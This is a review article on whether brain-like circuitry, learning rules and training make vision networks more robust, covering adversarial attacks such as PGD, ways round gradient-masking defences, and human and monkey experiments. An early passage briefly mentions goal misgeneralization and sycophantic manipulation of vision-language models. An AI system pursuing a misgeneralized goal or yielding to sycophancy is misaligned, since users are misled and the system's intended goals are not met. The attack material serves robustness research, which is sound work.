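# Brain-like learning rules and representations as sources of robustness in neural networks

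## What is claimed, and how robustness is measured

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. These networks recognise objects in ordinary photographs about as well as people do, but they fail in ways that people do not. A change to the pixels that no viewer would notice can make a network label a picture of a chihuahua as a microwave, and noise or blur that barely affects a person's accuracy can greatly reduce a network's.

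Many researchers in NeuroAI, the field between neuroscience and artificial intelligence, claim that networks built or trained more like brains will fail less on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source or situation than the training data. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, argued that standard vision networks only loosely resemble the primate visual system, and that imitating even one stage of it more closely should make them harder to fool. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, likewise describe language models as fragile under minor changes that don't affect people.

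*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI systems safer, gives the clearest version of the reasoning behind the claim. It distinguishes robust features of an image, which still predict the right label after the image changes somewhat, from non-robust features, which predict it equally well on the training images but stop doing so after a slight shift. Training rewards only success on the training images, and non-robust features are far more numerous, so networks come to depend on them. On this account, animal vision evolved over a very long time in real environments, where selection favoured robust features, so a network that copies the relevant part of the brain should favour them too.

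Brains prove that robust vision is possible, but they differ from artificial networks in wiring, learning, development and experience. Their robustness could come from any of these differences or from several together. Mineault and colleagues concede that it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain matter.

People who worry about the values of AI systems have also taken up the idea. A system that behaves as intended in training may, in a new situation, competently pursue a different goal that had only coincided with the intended one (goal misgeneralization). This looks similar to the misread photograph, because in both cases the system learned something that worked in training but fails elsewhere. Mineault and colleagues add that an AI that perceives the world differently from people may misinterpret human instructions. They also warn of "alien errors", mistakes no human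 or animal would make, such as taking a cow for a camel because it stands on sand. And they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that detailed simulations of human brains should inherit human motives and values.

These reasons differ greatly in how much of the brain a network must copy. Bostrom's argument concerns a simulation of the whole brain, whereas a network that imitates early vision copies nothing related to motives. Inheriting human motives is also not clearly desirable, since people wage war and seek power, so Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only selected properties. The narrower hope is that whatever makes perception robust would also improve value generalization, which means it would help goals and evaluative judgements learned in training to guide behaviour as intended in new situations. Researchers have begun to look for such benefits directly. *Gaslight, Gatekeep,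 V1-V3* (2026) relates the brain similarity of 12 vision-language models to their resistance to sycophantic manipulation, in which a user presses a model into agreeing with something false. Evidence about image recognition does not establish that the benefits for perception would extend to values.

### Five senses of "brain-like"

Researchers apply the word "brain-like" to at least five different properties, and a network can have any of them without the others.

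A network can contain fixed early-vision circuitry. The designer builds known facts about the eye or about V1 (the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision) into the network's first processing block, its front end, and leaves that block unchanged during training. Dapello and colleagues' front end begins with a bank of Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width. They drew the filters' properties from distributions measured in monkeys. Units modelled on V1's simple and complex cells follow, and the front end then adds random noise whose variance equals each unit's activity, as is roughly true of real neurons. The rest of the network is ordinary and is trained in the ordinary way.

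A network can resemble the brain by having internal responses that match neural recordings. To measure the match, an experimenter shows the same images to an animal and a network, then calculates how much of the variation in the neurons' responses the network's activity can predict. The recordings often come from V1 or from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage that supports object recognition. Some researchers use this match only as a score. Others train for it by adding an objective that pulls the network's responses towards the recorded ones (neural regularization). A network can predict V1 responses well without any built-in V1 circuitry, so circuitry and matched responses need separate treatment.

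A network can resemble the brain by learning with a rule that real synapses could plausibly carry out. It can also process images recurrently, with signals travelling backwards and sideways between units over time, as they do in the cortex. Most image classifiers instead pass each image through once, from input to output. A network's training experience can also be brain-like. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, whereas an infant sees a moving, unlabelled stream of a few rooms and faces, blurred in the first months.

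A robustness gain from one of these properties is not evidence that another improves robustness. For example, if a V1 front end makes a conventionally trained network more robust, that doesn't support the claim that biological learning rules do too.

### Backpropagation

Of the five, the learning rule needs the most explanation, because the biological proposals all react to one standard method, backpropagation. In a network with one hidden layer and, for simplicity, purely linear units, the input $x$ produces hidden activity $h = W_0x$ and output $y = Wh$, where $W_0$ and $W$ are matrices of connection weights. The error $e$ is the target minus the output. The output weights are easy to correct, since each changes in proportion to the error at its output unit times the activity of its hidden unit, $\Delta W \propto e\,h^{T}$. To correct $W_0$, backpropagation must calculate how much each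 hidden unit contributed to the error through its outgoing weights. It does this by sending the error back through the transpose of $W$, which is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, so that $\Delta W_0 \propto W^{T}e\,x^{T}$. In a deeper network, it repeats this layer by layer. Neuroscientists object to the use of $W^{T}$. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* explains that for every forward connection from neuron *a* to neuron *b*, the brain would need a backward connection from *b* to *a* of exactly equal strength. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem, because each neuron would somehow have to obtain the strengths of synapses further downstream. The brain has many two-way connections, but neuroscientists do not believe that it has such precise symmetry, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for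 deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016).

Lillicrap and colleagues proposed feedback alignment, which replaces $W^{T}$ with a fixed random matrix. Other researchers look for local learning rules, which change a connection using only signals available at that connection. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* uses a local rule, but under idealised conditions its error signals take exactly the form that backpropagation requires. If the cortex does something close to this, the learning rule can hardly explain why people see more robustly than networks. The weight transport objection is about anatomy, and it doesn't imply that a rule which avoids the problem will produce a more robust network.

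### Adversarial accuracy

"Robust" is as loosely defined as "brain-like". Researchers mostly measure robustness in four ways. Two count a network's correct answers under difficult conditions, and two compare its behaviour with a person's.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimization to make a model err. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with true label $y$. For each image, the worst permitted change is

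$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after this change. The result depends on the limit $\epsilon$ and on the norm, the way of measuring the size of a change. Under the common $L_\infty$ norm with $\epsilon = 4/255$, no colour value may move by more than 4 of its 255 steps. Under the $L_2$ norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may move a long way. An adversarial accuracy without its norm and its $\epsilon$ means very little.

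Nobody can compute $\delta^{*}$ exactly for a large network, so researchers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the subject. It starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. If the result lies outside the size limit, the method projects it back to the nearest permitted image, and the cycle repeats:

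$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. PGD is a white-box attack, one that uses the model's weights and gradients; a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

PGD finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so the reported accuracy is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. A weak attack makes any network look robust. An attack can fail because of gradient masking, where the gradient doesn't help it find adversarial perturbations even though they exist.

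The same mathematics yields the leading defence. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial perturbations of its own training images, and Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand the attack. In practice, each training step runs a few steps of PGD and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Dapello and colleagues note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and fits the network to the particular kind of attack used in training. Because it uses nothing from biology, it is the natural baseline for any brain-like component, and it is much harder to beat than an undefended network.

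### Corruption accuracy

Cameras meet fog more often than they meet adversaries. Common corruptions are noise, blur, weather and digital distortions applied to test images, and corruption accuracy is the share of distorted images that a network classifies correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an average over corruptions $c$ and labelled images:

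$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Nothing in the formula adapts to the network under test, so corruption accuracy describes the average case where adversarial accuracy describes the worst.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions. Many papers report mean corruption error instead of accuracy. This measure sums a network's errors over the five severities of each corruption type, divides the sum by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and averages the results over the 15 types. Lower scores are better. A good score can reflect general accuracy more than robustness to corruption. Suppose one network errs on 20% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones, and another on 40%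 and 62%. The first has the better corruption error, though its error rate rose by 40 percentage points and the other's by only 22. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing.

### Shape bias

A cat with the skin of an elephant is still a cat to most people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another, and asked people and networks to assign each image to one of 16 categories. The shape bias is

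$$\frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}.$$

Shape bias does not measure accuracy, because it excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 300 of 1,000 images and the texture in another 300 has a shape bias of 0.5. If it then loses most of its ability to recognise textures and names only 100 of them, its shape bias rises to 0.75, even though it still names the shape in only 300 images.

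### Error consistency

Two observers with equal accuracy may still fail on quite different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies predict. They count a trial as agreement when both observers are right or both are wrong. Observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors were independent would agree by chance at the rate

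$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

with $c_{\text{obs}}$ the observed agreement. Take a person and a network that are each right on 80 of 100 images. Expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. If they in fact agree on 76 images, $\kappa = (0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$. In plainer terms, each makes 20 errors and they share 8 of them, where chance would give 4.

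A kappa of zero means that the errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than that. Two systems that share a strategy should have a high kappa, but a high kappa doesn't prove that they share one, because different strategies can produce the same errors, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer was given, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing.

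Unequal accuracies also cap kappa. If a person is right on 95% of the images and a network on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35% of them, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, however human-like the network's errors are.

### How the measures come apart

A toy case shows how a network can gain on one measure of robustness and lose on another. In this case, images belong to two classes, and each image has one strong pixel and a hundred faint ones. The strong pixel is +2 in the first class and −2 in the second, while each faint pixel is +0.4 in the first class and −0.4 in the second. One network classifies images by the sign of the strong pixel, and the other uses the sign of the faint pixels' sum. Both networks undergo two separate tests. The first adds random noise with standard deviation 2 to every pixel, and the second lets an adversary change every pixel by up to 0.5.

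| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pixel only | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Sum of faint pixels | 100% | 98% | 0% |

Noise pushes some faint pixels up and others down, so most of it cancels in the sum. The adversary pushes all hundred the same way, and each move of 0.5 outweighs a signal of 0.4. Replacing the strong-pixel network with the faint-pixel one would therefore raise corruption accuracy by 14 points but reduce adversarial accuracy to zero. The effect extends beyond this toy example. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites a proof that neural networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

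A network can also become more accurate while its measured likeness to people falls. In the earlier example, the person and the network were each right on 80 of 100 images, and kappa was 0.25. If the network then improves until it makes no errors, expected and observed agreement are both 0.80. Kappa falls to zero because the network has no errors left to share with the person.

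## How robust human and monkey vision is

The case for copying the brain assumes that animal vision withstands image changes that break networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that as networks and their training sets have grown, machines have overtaken people at handling some kinds of image noise. Brains still seem far ahead on adversarial perturbations, and several groups have tested this by showing adversarial images to people and monkeys.

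Studies of human and monkey vision give perturbation sizes in different units. A convenient common unit is the root-mean-square (RMS) change per colour value, measured in levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A standard network input has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, which makes 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of $L_2$ length $\ell$ has an RMS size of $255\,\ell/\sqrt{150528} \approx 0.66\,\ell$ levels. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the RMS size is at most the limit.

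### Perturbations seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others. They gave some of ten networks an extra layer that blurred the image as the retina does, then optimized each perturbation to fool all ten at once. In the main test, they changed each colour value by at most 32 levels. A change of this size is visible, but a person with time to look still names the original object.

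In the experiment, 38 people saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. People make mistakes with such brief views even on clean images, which makes small effects measurable. The brief views also limit the brain's recurrent and top-down processing.

To test whether a perturbation causes errors just by degrading the image, Elsayed and colleagues also added it upside down, which keeps its statistics but breaks its match with the image. People were less accurate with the upright version than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001), and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse with the upright version.

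Another test used a slightly higher limit of 40 levels and gave people only wrong answers to choose from. For example, they might have to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. In all three groups of images, their choices matched the perturbation's target class more often than chance. Poor image quality cannot explain this bias.

The effect on accuracy was modest. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design, in which errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Their participant numbers match Elsayed and colleagues' in every condition, so this is probably the same data and should not count as a replication. The same perturbations fooled networks 57% to 89% of the time, even though those networks had not been used to make them.

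### Perturbations seen without a time limit

To study much smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked. In the most informative task, both images might be copies of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class. In some blocks of trials, the researchers asked which image looked more like a cat, and in others they asked about the other class. Because the pair stayed the same while the question changed, a general preference for the sharper or cleaner image could not produce the result.

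With perturbations limited to 2 levels, the 389 participants chose the image that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3% of trials. The human bias was statistically reliable and grew as the limit rose to 16 levels. Even at 16, people made few mistakes when naming a single perturbed image. The experiment therefore shows that people are sensitive to these perturbations, but not that the perturbations make them misidentify images.

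Forced-choice results need careful interpretation. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess how a machine would label adversarial images, and inferred that people and machines share some visual features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that much of the agreement came from people making educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, with only a short list of answers to choose from. When they controlled for the choice of images, answers and attack, agreement fell to near chance. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' result, because their perturbations are subtle and people gave different answers about the same pair of images when asked different questions. They also found that perturbations from two quite different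 network architectures both biased people, and they attribute the shared sensitivity more to the statistics of natural images than to any resemblance between the networks and the brain.

### Attacks designed with monkey neurons

Perturbations made for ordinary networks may simply be poor attacks on primates, so Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) built an attack from neural data in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They fitted a network to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in a monkey's IT, then altered pictures of human faces until the predicted response resembled the neurons' average response to monkey faces. They compared this method with others, including blending in the nearest monkey face and attacking an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks, at ten matched perturbation sizes from 14 to 28 levels RMS.

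Two monkeys looked at the images while electrodes recorded from their face-selective neurons. The monkeys did not report what they saw, so Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using the neurons' activity. With the largest alterations, the classifier labeled 19% of the human faces altered by the neuron-based method as monkey faces. People, who saw each image for a second or more, labeled 64% of them as monkey faces. The attack made for ordinary networks was largely ineffective on both species.

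From these curves, Yuan and colleagues estimated the size of change at which half the images succeed, using the best method for each direction. They measured size as mean squared error, the square of the RMS change.

| Intended change | People, MSE (RMS) | Ordinary networks, MSE (RMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 750 (27 levels) | 2.1 (1.4 levels) |
| Monkey face to human face | 550 (23 levels) | 4.3 (2.1 levels) |
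| Random noise to human face | 70 (8 levels, extrapolated) | 5,310 (73 levels) |

Yuan and colleagues describe the networks' thresholds for the two changes between species as over 100 times lower than people's. That ratio compares the squared sizes of the changes. In root-mean-square (RMS) terms, people tolerated changes about 11 to 19 times as large as the networks did.

For random noise the order reverses, because people readily see faces in it. But the network figure is high partly because the attack searched poorly. Replacing the noise with a photograph of a face would have worked at an MSE of about 1,880, which is lower than anything the attack found. The network also had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other classes, whereas people only had to choose between "face" and "not a face".

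### The sensitivity of single neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked neurons instead of decisions. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT, where each electrode may pick up several neurons. For site $i$ with response $r_i(x)$ to image $x$, they defined its sensitivity as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right],$$

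where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes spikes per second comparable with the arbitrary units of an artificial network.

Finding the maximum requires a search, which Guo and colleagues spread over six days. They began with an adversarially trained network and added an output for each recording site. Each day they used PGD to find perturbations that should raise or lower each output, showed the clean and perturbed images to the monkey, and retrained the network on the recorded responses for use in the next day's attacks. At an $L_2$ length of 1, or 0.7 levels RMS, the shifts in the recorded responses grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. When people were asked whether a perturbation of this size was present, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

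IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of a conventionally trained network, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. Small perturbations, with an average length of about 4 (2.6 levels), made images from a site's least preferred category evoke as strong a response as images from its most preferred one. At a length of 10, the response to images from the least preferred category rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

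### Why sensitive neurons need not mean fragile behaviour

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the apparent conflict with everyday vision. Object recognition in primates may be less robust than people believe, or some mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of neurons or further downstream.

Simple averaging would already correct a good deal. Suppose that a later brain area judges the category from the mean of $N$ neurons. For a small perturbation $\delta$, neuron $i$ changes by about $g_i \cdot \delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of its response with respect to the image. An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can shift that neuron by $\epsilon\|g_i\|$, but can shift the mean by only

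$$\epsilon\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\right\|.$$

If the gradients all have length $g$ and are at right angles to one another, this equals $\epsilon g/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 neurons, the mean is 100 times harder to move than any single neuron. If the gradients all point the same way, averaging gives no protection. The sensitivity of behaviour therefore depends on how closely the neurons' gradients align, which measurements of one site at a time do not show.

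Later recordings suggest that the weaknesses are at least partly separate. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) designed barely visible perturbations to excite one IT site and leave its neighbours alone. In one set of seven sites, responses at the three targeted sites rose by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, while the others typically stayed close to normal. Such a change could have little effect on a decision that pools many neurons. But the same method also pushed small groups of sites towards chosen patterns of activity. An attacker who knew which pattern represents "dog" in the brain might be able to produce it, though these recordings did not test what the monkeys perceived. Even less is certain about people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding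 axes* (2025) attacks models of human brain-imaging responses and treats the effect of this noise on the real responses as unknown.

### Why the attacks are unequal

PGD needs gradients, which an artificial network supplies exactly in one backward pass. Measuring a brain's gradients directly is impractical. Guo and colleagues showed each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100, which allows five images a second. At that rate, changing each of an image's 150,528 colour values once would take more than eight hours and yield only one very noisy gradient. To attack each artificial unit, Guo and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starting points, with 250 steps each.

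Attacks on brains must therefore come from a model, and their strength depends on how well the model matches the brain. Trials are also scarce. Yuan and colleagues had only four or five people judge each altered image, once each. A failed attack on a person is thus much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack on a network. This limitation makes human behaviour look more robust than it is. Guo and colleagues found that IT sites were more sensitive than adversarially trained units, and they may have underestimated the difference, because a better attack could only raise the sensitivity measured at the IT sites.

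Perturbations made with a better model can change human judgments much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At an $L_2$ length of 30, or 20 levels RMS, perturbations from a conventionally trained network had little effect. Perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

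Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also tried the attack on a second network with the same design and training but a different random starting point. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as this network. Even this comparison favours people, since the attack was made using a network nearly identical to the second one. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that people largely agree with one another on images where adversarially trained networks disagree, so the comparison also doesn't show that people and such networks draw the same category boundaries.

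At these sizes, changing one's answer may not be a mistake. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that an $L_2$ budget above 20, or 13 levels RMS, is enough to paste a new object into a picture. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's perturbations may have added real visual evidence for the new category, though not by crude pasting, since blending in images of that category had no effect at the same budget.

### What can be claimed at each size

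Human vision is far more robust than a conventionally trained network to every attack described here when the perturbation is about 2 levels RMS. Changes of this size reverse half of such a network's decisions about human and monkey faces, while the measured effect on people is a two-point bias in a forced choice. Adversarially trained networks are much closer to human robustness. The best estimate is that people withstand perturbations twice as large as these networks do, and a fairer attack could shrink that advantage.

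At a perturbation size of about 20 levels, people withstand random noise and perturbations made for conventional networks, but not those made with an adversarially trained one. At every size, their accuracy under current attacks is only an upper bound on their worst-case accuracy, which may be much lower. The same is true of a network's accuracy under PGD. Human behaviour is still a sensible target for robustness to small perturbations, but the sensitivity of individual IT neurons is a poor one because adversarial training already matches it without using any biology.

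## How weak tests make a network look robust

A weak attack makes any network look robust, so a failed attack proves little by itself. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, so a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Brain-inspired defences are especially prone to this problem because saturating responses, random noise and all-or-nothing thresholds, which are common in the brain, all interfere with the gradients that PGD depends on.

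### A gradient of zero

A sigmoid unit squashes any input into a value between 0 and 1. Consider a network that consists of one such unit and sees one pixel, whose brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(1000\,(x - 0.5)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The network answers "bright" if $f(x)$ is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. At $x = 0.6$ the sigmoid's input is 100, which puts the unit deep in the flat part of its curve. The slope there is

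$$f'(x) = 1000\,f(x)\,\big(1 - f(x)\big) \approx 4 \times 10^{-41}.$$

At standard precision, a computer rounds $f(0.6)$ to exactly 1, so it calculates a slope of 0. If PGD starts at the original image, it stays there no matter how many steps it takes, and the tester records a failed attack. But lowering the pixel by 0.11, to 0.49, changes the sigmoid's input to −10 and the answer to "dark".

An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient on a less steep copy of the network, with 10 in place of 1000. At $x = 0.6$ the copy's output is 0.73 and its slope is about 2, so the attacker can tell to lower the pixel. If the limit is 0.25, the attacker lowers it to 0.35, and the original network then outputs "dark".

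### A defence modelled on dendrites

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed saturation as a defence. They attributed the success of adversarial perturbations to the weakness seen earlier in the faint-pixel network, where many small changes add up to a wrong answer. Real neurons may avoid this because their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, contain active channels that limit simple addition to roughly 10 to 100 synapses. Beyond that, a branch behaves more like a switch, and small disturbances do not easily get through.

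Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites directly. They trained ordinary networks with an added penalty that pushed units into the flat parts of their response curves:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c\big(h_i^{l}\big).$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ is small where the response curve is flat. For sigmoid units, $\phi_c$ is the slope of the curve. The weight $\lambda$ increased gradually during training.

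The networks were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack takes one gradient step of the full permitted size, which here was a change of 0.25 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Sigmoid network, clean | Sigmoid network, FGSM | Convolutional network, clean | Convolutional network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0% | 99.4% | 5.6% |
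| Adversarial | 92.3% | 81.7% | 99.3% | 83.8% |
| Saturated | 97.0% | 94.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks, though they were not trained on adversarial perturbations. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried longer attacks, and in some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, 30 million gradient steps did not fool the saturated network. They attributed the robustness partly to flatness, since an image could change a great deal before the output changed. But flatness mainly hinders attacks that follow gradients. A small change to the image may still flip the decision, as in the one-pixel network.

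Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, showed that this had probably happened. They trained their own saturated sigmoid network, which scored 96.6% under ordinary FGSM. More than 98% of its gradient elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

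Brendel and Bethge then reduced the steepness of the sigmoids while computing the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar correction reduced the accuracy of a saturated network with a different type of unit from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Nayebi and Ganguli's second explanation does not depend on gradients. Their networks had a few very strong weights and many near zero, as synapses in the brain do, and they showed mathematically that such weights can make even a linear classifier harder to fool. Brendel and Bethge's networks developed similar weights and still failed, so any protection from them was too weak to matter at this limit.

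In their reply, Brendel and Bethge did not repeat the longer attacks. They also lacked the original code, so they could not be certain that their attack would break the original networks. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical artefact.

### Other ways to spoil a gradient

Some networks contain steps with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues examined, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

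The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 50% with pixel changes limited to $L_\infty$ = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 1% at half that limit and to 0% at the full limit. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80%, but the better attack reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the network less robust because the network had trained against a weak attack.

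Randomness hides the gradient differently. If a network adds fresh noise each time it sees an image, each gradient reflects one draw of the noise. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is 1, but individual draws have a standard deviation of 10. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time, and the mean of 400 draws 98%. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Against a defence that randomly silenced units, Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step, plus a fix for a numerical error, to reduce accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Tests of noisy V1 models should also average the gradient.

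An attack can also receive a clear gradient that is wrong. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is $2x$, but its backward pass uses a weight of −1 instead of 2. The attack calculates that raising $x$ will lower the score, so it raises $x$, and the score goes up instead. This can happen with learning rules such as feedback alignment, whose backward weights differ from the forward ones by design. Long chains of repeated computation also cause problems for attacks, because the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit as it passes backward through them.

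These faults were widespread. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading machine-learning meeting, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The two defences that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training.

### A defence modelled on eye movements

Better testing tools have not ended the problem. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a network inspired by the eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees objects at different levels of sharpness. The network receives copies of an image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.

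The network also classifies images from its intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when a perturbation makes a network misclassify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. They therefore trained a classifier on each of several layers and combined the scores with CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class. Finally, it takes a score below the top for each class, such as the third-highest, so that one badly wrong classifier cannot dominate the result.

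Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported adversarial accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. These accuracies rivalled those of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable features of the target class rather than what looked like noise, which suggested that its gradients were informative.

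Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the released code and first tested the attack itself. They altered the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images. They then built a stronger attack in stages:

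| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

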